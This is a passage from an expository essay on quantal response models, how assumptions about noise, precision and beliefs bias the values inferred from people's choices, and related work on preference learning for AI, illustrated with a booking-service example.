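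In a reply, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but argued that both sampling theories still do better than QRE. The differences are small whichever ranking is right, even though action-sampling equilibrium attributes people's mistakes to errors in belief and QRE to errors in choice.

### Could choices rule out quantal response?

A ranking shows which model did best, but all of the models could still be false. A stricter test is to check whether a model could have produced the observed choices. No such test can reject QRE if its disturbances are unrestricted, but a test can reject it under the conditions that Goeree and colleagues place on choice probabilities.

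In one matching game, Player 1 gets 80 points when the players choose Up and Left, and every other win is worth 20. Up is better for Player 1 if Player 2 plays Left more than 20% of the time, and Left is better for Player 2 if Player 1 plays Up less than half the time. Under the conditions, people choose better actions more often than worse ones and equally good actions equally often.

Suppose Player 1 played Up half the time or less. Left would then be at least as good as Right, so Player 2 would play it at least half the time. But that would make Up the better action, so Player 1 would play it more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption. Player 1 must therefore play Up more than half the time. This makes Right the better reply, so Player 2 plays Left less than half the time. Since Player 1 favours Up, it must be the better action, so Player 2 must play Left more than 20% of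 the time.

So every QRE that meets the conditions has Up above 50% and Left between 20% and 50%, whatever the precision or the shape of the noise. If Player 2 chose Left only 10% of the time in a large sample, we could reject all of them. A result inside these ranges would be less conclusive, because the earlier predictions from cognitive hierarchy (89% Up and 28% Left) and its quantal version (74% and 45%) also fall there. People who reason in steps and hold mistaken beliefs could therefore look like quantal responders with correct ones.

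Separating the two explanations requires data on beliefs, such as Friedman and Ward's, or data from other games. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer designed experiments to separate them and found significant evidence of noisy choice that responds to payoffs. They also found evidence, in only some games, that people differ in precision and think others are less precise than themselves.

### Noise that depends on the game

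All the models so far use the same precision for every game. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues had enough data to test this assumption in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025). They generated 2,416 games with two actions per player. Each of 4,673 people played 20 of these games, with a new opponent each time and no feedback until the end. The resulting 93,460 choices cover 17 times as many games as Wright and Leyton-Brown's collection.

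They also trained a neural network to predict choices directly from the payoffs, without any theory of behaviour. It predicted better than every other model, so they used it as a benchmark. A model's completeness is 0% if it predicts no better than random choice and 100% if it predicts as well as the network. Nash equilibrium scored 22%. The table below gives results from the 2024 preprint by Zhu and colleagues for other models that use the same parameters in every game. All of these models include quantal response.

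| Model | Basic version | With risk aversion | With risk aversion and separate beliefs about others' noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 77.5% | 82% | – |
| Level 2 | 76.5% | 79% | 86% |
| Level 3 | 75% | 79% | 86.5% |
| QRE | 76.5% | 78% | 86% |

In the last column, people can be wrong about how noisy others are. This addition doesn't apply to level-1 players, who expect their opponents to choose at random. Models with two steps of reasoning, three steps, or equilibrium predict about equally well. The additions made more difference than the choice between level-k and QRE.

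Zhu and colleagues then let neural networks set the parameters separately for each game. When everyone stayed at level 2 but precision and beliefs about others' precision varied by game, completeness rose to 96%. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well raised it only to 97%. They also found that variation in people's own precision mattered more than variation in their beliefs about others' precision.

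To see why some games are harder than others, consider one that participants saw. Choosing A paid them 17 points if the other player chose C and 30 if the other chose D. Choosing B paid 34 and 15. B is better by 17 points in one case and A by 15 in the other, but if both cases are equally likely, the averages are 24.5 and 23.5. The person has to weigh two large differences to find a one-point advantage. The researchers measure this difficulty by taking half of each difference, adding them, and subtracting the difference between the averages:

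17/2 + 15/2 − 1 = 15

If A always gave 10 points more than B, the same measure would be 5 + 5 − 10 = 0, and the choice would be easy.

An index of complexity combines this measure with others, such as how many steps of reasoning it takes to reach an equilibrium. People were less precise in games with a high index. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people also took longer over complex games (a correlation of 0.23) and felt less sure that they had chosen well (0.24). These modest correlations support the idea that complex games are harder, but a low fitted precision could also mean that the model describes some games badly. The features in the index account for only about a third of the variation in precision between games.

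### Precision is not a constant of the person

The recommended quantal cognitive hierarchy model has a λ of 0.20 when payoffs are in cents, or 20 when they are in dollars. This is 40 times the precision of the person in the booking example. A person this precise, choosing between two options, would pick the better one 73% of the time if it were worth five cents more, and almost always if it were worth a dollar more. But most of the experiments behind this estimate paid only one to three cents per point. The estimate may not hold for larger sums, especially since logit QRE tends to exaggerate how much people respond to the stakes.

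Estimates of precision (λ) vary even within one set of data. In quantal level-k, the precision of level-2 players is 0.56 when payoffs are measured in cents, more than three times that of level-1 players. When Wright and Leyton-Brown gave level-0 players a richer set of rules, the estimated λ for everyone else became much higher and much less certain. They point out that quantal response describes people's mistakes but also compensates for errors in the rest of the model. A fitted λ therefore partly measures the model's own errors.

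People may also play differently depending on whether their opponent is a human or an AI. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes in which people played a guessing game against humans and against a language model. They chose significantly lower numbers against the language model, as they would if they expected it to reason further than a human would. Estimates of how people reason about each other may therefore not apply when the leader is an AI.

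A change in precision can look like a change in what people want. Suppose the booking service stops displaying *x* and instead publishes complicated rules that imply the same 50% chance. The person still estimates the chance correctly, but the extra difficulty lowers their precision from 0.5 to 0.25, and their request rate falls from 62% to 56%. If the service still assumes a precision of 0.5, it will conclude that the slot is now worth $9 to them instead of $10, although its value to them has not changed.

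### Why good predictions can give wrong values

Most of these studies treat money as the measure of value, but people may care about other things. In Zhu and colleagues' complexity index, the most heavily weighted feature was how much more the person could win than the other player. The model predicted noisier play when this gap was large. But someone who dislikes unequal outcomes might deliberately turn down the action that pays them most, and a model that counts only their own winnings would treat this as noise.

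Risk aversion causes a similar problem. Suppose a person in the booking example is indifferent between requesting and taking the $4 credit when *x* is 0.4. If they are risk-neutral, the slot is worth 4/0.4 = $10 to them. If they instead dislike risk enough to value a coin toss for $10 at only $3.80, the same indifference point means the slot is worth about $17 under the form of risk aversion that Zhu and colleagues use. Both accounts predict the person's behaviour equally well as long as the credit is $4. The service could distinguish them by offering an $8 credit, because a risk-neutral person would then start requesting at an *x* of 0.8 and the risk-averse person at about 0.67.

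Models that predict almost equally well can also give different estimates of how many people think strategically at all. With the four simple rules, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated that 37% of people were level 0. Adding graded versions of the same rules, which score each action by how good its outcomes are, improved predictions slightly and raised the estimate to 65%.

This share matters because level-0 choices can reveal very little about values. The level-0 person described earlier, who mixes a best-case rule with a worst-case rule, would request 42% of the time whether the slot was worth $5 or $500 to them, because neither rule's recommendation would change. A service that knew these rules could predict the request rate perfectly but could infer only that the slot is worth more than $4 to them.

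## How does a wrong assumption about noise change the inferred values?

An analyst must supply a precision, λ, before the quantal response rule can turn a request rate into a value. Analysts often take λ from earlier experiments. Wu and colleagues, whose method lets a leader infer a follower's payoffs from noisy responses, treat it as known. They cite one estimate of 7.6 and others between 4 and 16, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. Since these estimates differ by up to a factor of four, and precision also varies between games, an assumed precision will usually be wrong.

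### The bias from a wrong precision

In the booking example, the true log-odds of requesting are λ(*xv* − 4). Suppose the service has enough data to know these log-odds exactly, but assumes a precision of *L* instead of λ. It looks for the value *v̂* that would produce the same log-odds under its own assumption:

*L*(*xv̂* − 4) = λ(*xv* − 4)

Dividing by *L*, adding 4 and dividing by *x* gives

*v̂* = 4/*x* + (λ/*L*)(*v* − 4/*x*)

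The first term, 4/*x*, is the slot value at which a person would be indifferent between requesting and taking the credit. The service gets this term right whatever precision it assumes, but the value it infers is λ/*L* times as far from the indifference point as the true value is. The inferred value is therefore too close to that point when the service overstates the person's precision, and too far from it when the service understates it. The table shows what the service infers when the true value is $10 and the true precision is 0.5.

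| *x* | Indifference point, 4/*x* | Assumes 0.25 | Assumes 0.5 | Assumes 1 | Assumes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $13.33 | $6.67 | $10 | $11.67 | $12.50 |
| 0.4 | $10.00 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 0.5 | $8.00 | $12 | $10 | $9 | $8.50 |
| 0.8 | $5.00 | $15 | $10 | $7.50 | $6.25 |

At *x* = 0.5, the person takes the credit on 38% of visits and makes a request on the other 62%. If the service assumes they choose carefully, it infers that a request is only slightly better than the credit. If it assumes they choose carelessly, it infers that a request is much better, because a careless person would need a large difference in value to choose it 62% of the time.

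The indifference point depends on the service's strategy and the size of the credit, not on the person. A service that assumes a precision of 1 infers a value of $11.67 if it grants 30% of requests and $7.50 if it grants 80%. An operator comparing the two figures might think that scarcity makes people want early appointments more, even though nothing about the person has changed.

More visits at the same *x* narrow the confidence interval but do not correct the estimate. After 100 visits at *x* = 0.5, a service that assumes a precision of 1 would typically have a 95% confidence interval of about $8.20 to $9.80. After 10,000 visits, the interval would be $8.92 to $9.08. Collecting data at a second value of *x* is more useful, because the two estimates then disagree and the service can see that something is wrong. It could still miss the problem if it fits a single value to all the data. With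 equal numbers of visits at 0.3 and 0.5, maximum likelihood gives about $9.68, which hides the gap between the separate estimates of $11.67 at 0.3 and $9 at 0.5.

The published estimates show how large these errors could be in practice. If the $10 slot counts as 1, the person's precision of 0.5 per dollar is 5 on the scale that Wu and colleagues use. Assuming 4 or 16 instead gives values of $10.50 or $8.63 at *x* = 0.5, and $11.25 or $6.56 at *x* = 0.8. The service could not do this conversion itself, because it would need to know the largest payoff, which is the value it is trying to infer.

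### Perfect best response as the extreme case

As the assumed precision grows, the estimate approaches 4/*x*, which is $8 at *x* = 0.5. An analyst who assumes strict best response also gets $8, but for a different reason. Under that assumption, a person whose value is above $8 requests on every visit, and a person whose value is below $8 never does. If *v* is 10, the probability of 62 requests and 38 credits is 1^62 × 0^38 = 0. Only a value of exactly $8 allows a mixed record, because the person then doesn't care which option they get.

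If the service also has a mixed record at *x* = 0.3, only a value of exactly $13.33 fits that record. Every possible value then gives the combined data a probability of zero, so maximum likelihood cannot choose between them. Goeree and colleagues require every action to have some chance of being chosen, partly so that the model is logically consistent with any data.

A simple fix is to assume that the person picks the worse option on a fixed share of visits, however much the mistake costs. The best-fitting values are then those that imply the fewest mistakes. Any value between $8 and $13.33 implies mistakes on 38% of visits at each setting, while a value outside that range implies mistakes on 62% of visits at one of them. All values inside the range fit the data equally well, so the service gets a range rather than a single estimate.

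### What the majority choice still shows

The same bounds follow from the weaker assumption that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. A request rate above 50% at *x* = 0.5 means that 0.5*v* is more than $4, so *v* is above $8. A rate below 50% at *x* = 0.3 means that 0.3*v* is less than $4, so *v* is below $13.33. Neither bound depends on the precision.

The service can narrow the range by trying probabilities in between. The request rate is exactly 50% at *x* = 0.4, which gives a value of 4/0.4 = $10. This is the row in the table above where every assumed precision gives the right answer. But rates near 50% take many visits to classify. At *x* = 0.45 the person requests 56% of the time, and the service would need roughly 250 visits to distinguish this rate clearly from 50%.

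The assumption can also fail. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, ran a matching game experiment in which participants tended to mistakenly choose the action at the top of the screen. If the position of the request button made a request seem 50 cents better than it is, the 50% point would move from *x* = 0.4 to *x* = 0.35, and the service would infer a value of $11.43.

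Larger failures are possible with three or more options. Goeree and colleagues imagine options worth 1, 2 and 3, where only the worst one has highly variable noise. A person would then pick the worst option fairly often and the middle one almost never. In 2005 they knew of no systematic evidence that people behave like this.

### Recovering precision and value together

A service that needs a number rather than bounds can estimate the precision λ along with the value *v*. The log-odds of requesting are λ*v* × *x* − 4λ, a straight line in *x*. They are −0.5 at *x* = 0.3 and 0.5 at *x* = 0.5, so the slope is 5 and the intercept is −2. The intercept is −4λ, so λ is 0.5, and the slope is λ*v*, so *v* is 10.

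With 100 visits at each of the two settings, 0.3 and 0.5, the standard error of the estimated value is about $0.73. It would be $0.71 if the service already knew the precision. The difference is small because the settings lie on either side of the 50% point, so a wrong precision pushes their two estimates in opposite directions. If the service used 0.5 and 0.8 instead, the standard error would be $1.47 without knowing the precision and $0.56 with it.

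The method assumes that precision is the same at both settings. If it is actually 0.5 at *x* = 0.3 but only 0.25 at *x* = 0.5, the service would infer a precision of 0.41 and a value of $9.23. The service can test the assumption with a third setting, because the three log-odds should lie on a line if precision is constant. The line through the first two predicts an 80% request rate at *x* = 0.8, but a person with a precision of 0.5 there would request 88% of the time.

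The method also depends on knowing the anchor payoff. Suppose the credit is a voucher whose worth to the person, *c*, is unknown. The slope is still λ*v* = 5 and the intercept is −λ*c* = −2, so the ratio *v*/*c* is 2.5, but the data can't determine *v* or *c* separately. A slot worth $10, a voucher worth $4 and a precision of 0.5 produce the same behaviour at every *x* as $20, $8 and 0.25. This scale ambiguity arises because multiplying every value by a number and dividing the precision by the same number leaves behaviour unchanged.

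The booking example contains a second anchor that is easy to overlook, because it assumes that a refused request is worth nothing to the person. Suppose that a refusal annoys them as much as losing a dollar. Someone like this who values the slot at $11.50 and has a precision of 0.4 would have log-odds of

0.4 × (11.5*x* − (1 − *x*) − 4) = 5*x* − 2

This is the same line as before, so we need to vary something other than *x* to tell the two people apart. Varying the credit works because λ alone determines how much an extra dollar of credit changes the log-odds. If the credit rose to $8 at *x* = 0.5, the first person's request rate would fall to 18% and the second's to 25%.

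Other work treats the missing anchor as part of a wider problem. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that noisy choices reveal only differences between actions, so raising the value of every option equally does not affect the choices. Wu and colleagues likewise recover only differences between the follower's payoffs, and show that these are enough to work out the leader's best strategy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with both anchors in place, where a serving player earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With these values fixed, the player's choices can reveal their beliefs.

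### Blind inverse game theory

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study the scale ambiguity in games where one player's gain is the other's loss and both players are noisy. They describe noise by its temperature, τ = 1/λ, and treat payoffs as a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights θ. Taking logarithms of the logit formula gives an equation for each pair of actions:

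difference in expected payoff = τ × log of the ratio of the two choice probabilities

These equations have the form *X*θ = τ*y*, where *X* comes from the features and the observed play, and *y* contains the logarithms. If θ and τ satisfy them, multiplying both by the same positive number gives another solution. A very rational player with little at stake therefore looks the same as a very noisy player with a lot at stake.

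They solve this by assuming that the length of θ, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is known. They prove that the data then determine θ and τ uniquely if and only if two conditions hold. The rank condition requires as many independent equations as weights. The non-uniformity condition requires that the players not choose every action equally often, because if they did, *y* would be zero and τ would disappear from the equations.

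The same algebra works in the booking example, although only one side is noisy there. The unknown weights are the value of the slot, *v*, and the value of the voucher, *c*:

0.3*v* − *c* = −0.5τ

0.5*v* − *c* = 0.5τ

A single value of *x* would give one equation for two weights and fail the rank condition. The two values together give *v* = 5τ and *c* = 2τ. If the service sets the length to 1, it infers that the slot is worth 0.93, the voucher is worth 0.37 and the temperature is 0.19. If it knew the true length in dollars, which is √(10² + 4²) = 10.77, it would infer $10, $4 and $2. The slot is worth 2.5 vouchers either way. Virk and colleagues show that assuming a wrong length preserves such ratios in general, and in their simulations the direction of θ stayed accurate even when the assumed length was wrong by a factor of ten.

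They also simulated what happens when an analyst assumes a temperature instead. The games had ten actions per player, five weights with a total length of 1, and a true temperature of 2. Each estimate used 10,000 observations.

| Assumption | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Temperature is 1 | 0.50 |
| Temperature is 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Temperature is 4 | 1.04 |
| Length is 1 (correct), temperature estimated | 0.12 |

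The two large errors come almost entirely from getting the scale of the weights wrong. The true weight vector has length 1, so assuming half the true temperature, which halves every weight, gives an error of 0.5. Assuming double the true temperature doubles every weight and gives an error of 1. Either mistake matters little to an analyst who needs only the relative weights.

The gain in the last row also depends on knowing the true length of the weights. The method doesn't need the temperature, but the length is just as hard to know about a real person. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which concerns tailoring AI models to individual users, removes the ambiguity in a similar way by making the weights add up to 1. Rules like these are a sensible way to compare how much a person cares about different things, but they can't show how many dollars an early appointment is worth.

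### When is a wrong precision harmless?

If all the values are unknown and one precision applies to every choice, assuming the wrong precision multiplies all the inferred values by the same number. If the service must also infer the voucher's value and assumes a precision of 1, it will infer 5 for the slot and 2 for the voucher, instead of 10 and 4. These values still rank the options correctly at every *x* and predict the request rate exactly.

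Much language model training takes this form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a model learns a score for each answer that predicts their choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard approaches treat precision as a single fixed number. This doesn't distort the ranking of the answers if precision really is the same for every comparison.

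A wrong assumption about precision matters when the service compares people. Suppose two people value the slot at 10 and the voucher at 4, but one has a precision of 0.5 and the other 0.25. If the service assumes 0.5 for both, it will infer that the second person values the slot at 5 and the voucher at 2. A service that gave slots to whoever seemed to want them most would therefore favour people who choose more consistently.

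Pooling data from different people causes a subtler error. Suppose everyone values the slot at $10 and the credit at $4, but half of them have a precision of 0.25 and half have a precision of 2. Their combined request rate is 72% at *x* = 0.5 and 87% at *x* = 0.8. Fitting one line to the log-odds gives a precision of 0.14 and a value of about $21.50. The combined rate rises slowly because the noisier half still sometimes take the credit when *x* is high. Only a very low precision fits that slow rise, and with precision that low, only a very high value fits how often people request the slot. If the service had used *x* = 0.3 and *x* = 0.5, the errors would have cancelled and it would have inferred $10.

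Hoelzemann and colleagues credit Golman with showing that a population of logit choosers with different precisions does not follow the logit formula as a whole. There is evidence that this affects real tests. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) rejected quantal response equilibrium in the pooled data from a series of matching games, but could not reject quantal response for more than half of the individual subjects.

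Precision can also vary between comparisons made by the same person. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes between comparisons that are hard because the two answers are nearly equally good and comparisons that are hard because the difference is difficult to notice, such as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. People split close to 50–50 in both cases, so the standard model treats both as a small difference in value.

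Xing shows that a wrong assumption about noise can reverse a ranking even when the majority picks the better answer in every pair. For example, suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and people compare each pair equally often.

| Comparison | Difference in value | Precision | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B or C | 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| A or C | 2 | 0.05 | 52.5% |

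A wins 52.5% of its comparisons. B loses narrowly to A but beats C easily, so it wins 54.9% overall. When every pair appears equally often, the standard model ranks answers by their share of wins, so it wrongly puts B first. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not correct the ranking.

One sign of this problem is that the log-odds aren't additive. If a single score for each answer explained the choices, the log-odds for A over C would equal those for A over B plus those for B over C. Here the log-odds for A over C are 0.1 instead of 0.6. Xing found inconsistencies of this kind, larger than chance would explain, in votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare language models. In a separate dataset of perceptual comparisons, the equivalent of precision varied sixfold between people. The Arena result rules out a single score for each model, but differences in voters'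 tastes could produce the same pattern as differences in attention.

### Can the right noise explain any values?

All these calculations assume that the noise has the logit form. Without some such restriction, QRE can fit any behaviour, whatever the payoffs. Haile and colleagues point out that we then can't infer values from behaviour in a single game, because any payoffs could have produced it. They stress that this is worse than having several possible answers, because the data would contain no information about the payoffs.

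For example, the service could explain a 62% request rate at *x* = 0.5 by assuming that the slot is worth only $5. A request is then worth $2.50, which is $1.50 less than the credit. But if a disturbance makes a request seem $2 better on 62% of visits and $3.26 worse on the rest, the disturbance averages zero and a request seems better than the credit exactly 62% of the time. Other disturbances that average zero could explain the same rate for a slot worth $1 or $100.

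The conditions that Goeree and colleagues place on choice probabilities exclude such disturbances. In one matching game, only a sixth of all possible combinations of choice rates satisfy them. The conditions also restrict unknown payoffs, but not by much. In the earlier matching game, every win is worth 20 points except that Player 1 gets a special prize for Up and Left. If Player 1 plays Up 72% of the time and Player 2 plays Left 39% of the time, Up must be the better action for Player 1. So 0.39 times the prize must exceed 0.61 × 20, which means the prize is more than 31 points. The prize is actually 80 points, and these two rates set no upper limit on it.

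Observing people in several games can reveal more, provided that the noise has the same distribution in each. In the booking example, the service can raise *x* from 0.5 to 0.6 and then increase the credit until the request rate returns to 62%. The higher chance makes a request worth 0.1*v* more, so the extra credit that offsets it must also equal 0.1*v*. The rate returns to 62% when the credit has risen by $1, to $5, so *v* is $10. The service doesn't need to know the precision or the shape of the noise. Even a constant preference for the top button wouldn't matter, because it would affect both situations equally.

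Hoelzemann and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an experimenter varies the money at stake across games while each person's values and noise stay the same, the choices determine both the noise distribution and how much the person values different sums. The choices also provide more information than this requires, so the experimenter can test QRE as well as fit it. In simulations where the players used level-k reasoning instead, the test almost always rejected QRE.

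The simulations also showed that a wrong assumption about noise or the value of money could raise a test's rate of wrongly rejecting QRE from the intended 5% to more than 90%. In the laboratory data, the test rejected QRE for 70% of participants under the usual assumptions and 30% under flexible ones. The data strongly rejected the logit formula. Participants made more very small and very large errors than it predicts, and fewer moderate ones.

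The weak point is the assumption that noise stays the same when payoffs change. Haile and colleagues cite several studies in which the best-fitting noise varied with the scale of the payoffs. Goeree and colleagues observe that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They describe an alternative formula in which choices depend on the ratio of two payoffs instead of their difference. This formula fitted the data better in an experiment by Laury and Holt with stakes from a few dollars to several hundred.

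If this formula described the person in the booking example, the test with the rising credit would give the wrong value for *v*. A request at *x* = 0.5 is worth 5/4 of the credit. At *x* = 0.6 it is worth $6, and the ratio returns to 5/4 when the credit reaches $4.80. The service would conclude that 0.1*v* is 80 cents, so *v* is $8. It would get $8 for anybody, whatever the slot was worth to them, because raising *x* by a fifth always cancels a rise of a fifth in the credit. The 50% point would still give the correct $10, so it is the better method if noise grows with the stakes. The test with the rising credit is better if people favour the top button.

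### Could the person want the opposite?

Request rates alone can't show whether taking the credit was a mistake or the right decision that day. Liu and Maccheroni (2023) explain in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations* that the result of Haile and colleagues forced researchers to distinguish between two versions of QRE. The original version treats every choice as right for the person, while the one that Goeree and colleagues defend allows mistakes.

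Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this ambiguity into a general impossibility argument. They model a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

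The request rates in the booking example fit all of the following people equally well.

| | Value of the slot | Value of the credit | How they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants both | $10 | $4 | Usually picks the better option (λ = 0.5) |
| Wants neither | −$10 | −$4 | Usually picks the worse option (λ = −0.5) |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Follows a habit that happens to match these rates |

The second person's log-odds are −0.5 × (−10*x* + 4), which equals 0.5 × (10*x* − 4). This matches the first person's log-odds at every *x*, so no choice of *x* could distinguish the two people. Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider the scale ambiguity a problem, because rescaling values doesn't change which outcomes a person prefers. Reversing the values, however, reverses every preference, so an AI that acted on the second row would try to keep the person away from both appointments and money.

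Preferring the simplest explanation would probably not rule out the second and third rows, even if they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, the reversed explanation is almost as simple as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. An explanation that consists of the behaviour itself and an empty reward is about as simple as any explanation can be. They argue that the true explanation is probably more complicated, because it must also specify which parts of the behaviour are biases and how large each bias is.

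This last step is the least secure, and the paper presents it as a conjecture. A true account of someone's wants and biases could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, since the behaviour is complicated too. The same argument also seems to make simplicity useless in physics, where laws could merely list every event in the history of the universe, yet few people accept that conclusion. But these objections don't rule out the reversed person, because that explanation is nearly as short as the correct one, however complicated the correct one is.

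Armstrong and Mindermann think it may still be possible to infer values. People judge what others want all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few would be enough for data to settle the rest.

The anchor payoff is an assumption of this kind. By treating the $4 credit as worth $4, the service assumes that the person would rather have money than not, which excludes the second and third rows. Experimenters who pay their subjects make the same assumption. It is much weaker than assuming perfect rationality, but it isn't quite enough, because the service must also assume that the person judges appointments as well as they judge money. Someone who always overestimates the benefit of an early slot, choosing as if it were worth $10 when they get only $5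 of benefit from it, would respond to every change in *x* and in the credit exactly as the first person does.

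## What if people misjudge the AI's strategy as well as choosing noisily?

Quantal response allows for careless choices, but it assumes that people know the strategy they are responding to. Someone who overestimates their chance of getting an appointment will request one more often. A service that doesn't account for this mistake will infer that they want the appointment more than they do.

### How wrong beliefs change the inferred value

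Suppose the booking service stops displaying *x*, or the person doesn't trust the figure it displays. If they believe the probability of a grant is *b*, their log-odds of requesting are λ(*bv* − 4). A service that has the right precision but assumes correct beliefs infers the value *v̂* that satisfies

λ(*xv̂* − 4) = λ(*bv* − 4)

This gives *v̂* = *v* × *b*/*x*. Someone who thinks their chance is 60% when it is 50% seems to value the slot 20% more than they do. The precision cancels out, so the error is the same for careful and careless people.

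A level-1 person believes *b* is 0.5, so they request the $10 slot 62% of the time whatever the service does. The service infers a value of $16.67 if *x* is 0.3 and $8.33 if *x* is 0.6. The inferred value also falls as *x* rises when the service overstates precision, so the service can't identify which mistake it is making from this pattern alone.

Beliefs that are right on average can also mislead the service, as with the person who judges *x* from four randomly chosen past requests and best-responds to what they see. If the service fits a precision and a value to this person's request rates at *x* = 0.3 and *x* = 0.5, it infers a value of $10.29. Although that estimate looks excellent, the service would infer the same value for anyone whose true value is between $8 and $16, because they would all request whenever it had granted at least two of the four.

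People can also overlook an option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both will infer that they like flashy packaging and paying more. In the booking example, the person might know *x* but miss the credit on 30% of visits and request a slot on each of those visits. Their request rate at *x* = 0.5 would then rise to 74%, and the inferred value would rise to about $12.10.

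In one of Freedman and colleagues' simulations, a person considered only routes that ended at a goal, so they demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed that the person had rejected a route that avoided the lava, and it learned a very inaccurate reward function. Some of the other mismatches in the study did no harm on average, but the worst led the robot to infer the opposite of the truth.

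### A perfect fit with the wrong value

Few people ignore the service's behaviour completely. A simple way to describe partial knowledge is to suppose that beliefs lie between the truth and an even chance:

*b* = α/2 + (1 − α)*x*

The weight α measures how strongly the person's beliefs are anchored to 0.5. It is 0 for someone with correct beliefs and 1 for the level-1 person. If α is 0.5, the person thinks that a probability of 0.3 is 0.4 and that a probability of 0.8 is 0.65.

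Putting this belief into the quantal response rule gives

log-odds of requesting = λ(1 − α)*v* × *x* − λ(4 − α*v*/2)

This is a straight line in *x*, as it would be for someone with correct beliefs. With α = 0.5, *v* = 10 and λ = 0.5, the line is 2.5*x* − 0.75. A person with correct beliefs who values the slot at $13.33 and has a precision of 0.1875 has the same line, so the two people behave identically at every *x*.

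The checks that guarded against a wrong precision don't help here. The log-odds at three settings lie on a line, so nothing in them shows that the service's model is wrong. The request rate is 50% at *x* = 0.3, so the service infers a value of 4/0.3 = $13.33 whatever precision it assumes.

In general, the fitted value is (1 − α)*v*/(1 − α*v*/8) and the fitted precision is λ(1 − α*v*/8). The table shows the results when α and λ are both 0.5.

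| True value | Fitted value | Fitted precision |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | $4.80 | 0.31 |
| $8 | $8.00 | 0.25 |
| $10 | $13.33 | 0.19 |
| $12 | $24.00 | 0.13 |
| $14 | $56.00 | 0.06 |

Anchoring makes people respond less to changes in *x*. The service therefore infers a low precision, and then needs an extreme value to explain why someone who chooses so noisily requests so often. The estimate is right for a person whose value is $8, because that person is indifferent at *x* = 0.5, where anchored beliefs are correct. A person whose value is above $16 requests more than half the time even when the service grants nothing. No positive precision fits that behaviour, so the service would at least detect a problem.

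Rogers and colleagues give a reason to expect both kinds of error in the same people. Their model limits how precise each player can imagine others to be. The limit is lower for less precise players, and the least precise expect nearly random behaviour from everyone. They defend this by citing evidence that people are often overconfident about their relative skill, and by appealing to the mental effort of imagining many kinds of opponent. If people think about a booking service in the same way, those who choose most carelessly will also have the most strongly anchored beliefs.

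### Telling beliefs and values apart

The service observes a line with two coefficients but must infer three unknowns: the value, the precision and the degree of anchoring. So it needs another source of information.

The service could ask people what they believe. The anchored person is indifferent at *x* = 0.3 and would say their chance is about 0.4, so 0.4*v* = 4 and *v* is $10. A single answer may be unreliable, though, as the variation in Friedman and Ward's experiment suggests. If this person said 0.3 or 0.5, the service would infer $13.33 or $8.

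Feedback is another possibility. If the service publishes its record and the person learns the true probabilities, their request rate will fall from 50% to 38% at *x* = 0.3 and rise from 78% to 88% at *x* = 0.8. The well-informed person with a value of $13.33 would keep the same request rate. Feedback works less well if people learn only from their own requests, because a pessimist who rarely requests a slot will rarely find out they were wrong.

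We can infer people's beliefs from known payoffs without asking about them. Each extra dollar of credit lowers the log-odds of requesting by λ. If the service also pays a cash bonus whenever it grants a request, each dollar of bonus raises the log-odds by λ*b*, because the person expects to receive it with probability *b*. Dividing the bonus effect by the credit effect gives *b*. For the anchored person at *x* = 0.3, the bonus effect is 0.2 and the credit effect is 0.5, so *b* is 0.4 and the value is again $10. This assumes that the bonus doesn't change what people believe, but some might suspect that a service offering bonuses grants fewer requests.

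Varying only the credit is less reliable. It would distinguish the anchored person from the well-informed one, since a credit of $8 at *x* = 0.5 lowers their request rates to 18% and 44% respectively. But someone who underestimates every probability by half and values the slot at $20 would behave like a well-informed person who values it at $10, whatever the credit.

### Why do people bid too much in auctions?

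Economists have argued for decades about beliefs and values in first-price auctions. Each bidder knows what the prize is worth to them and submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. A lower bid leaves more profit but is less likely to win. In experiments, people usually bid more than they would in equilibrium if they all cared only about their average winnings.

The value we should infer from a bid depends on the reason for this overbidding. Suppose there are two bidders, each with a value equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. In the standard equilibrium, each bids half their value, so a $5 bid implies a value of $10. Risk-averse bidders give up some profit for a better chance of winning. In a common model, winning a prize worth *v* with a bid of *B* gives a utility of (*v* − *B*)^(1 − *r*), where *r* measures risk aversion. The equilibrium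 bid is then *v*/(2 − *r*), so if *r* is 0.6, a $5 bid implies a value of $7.

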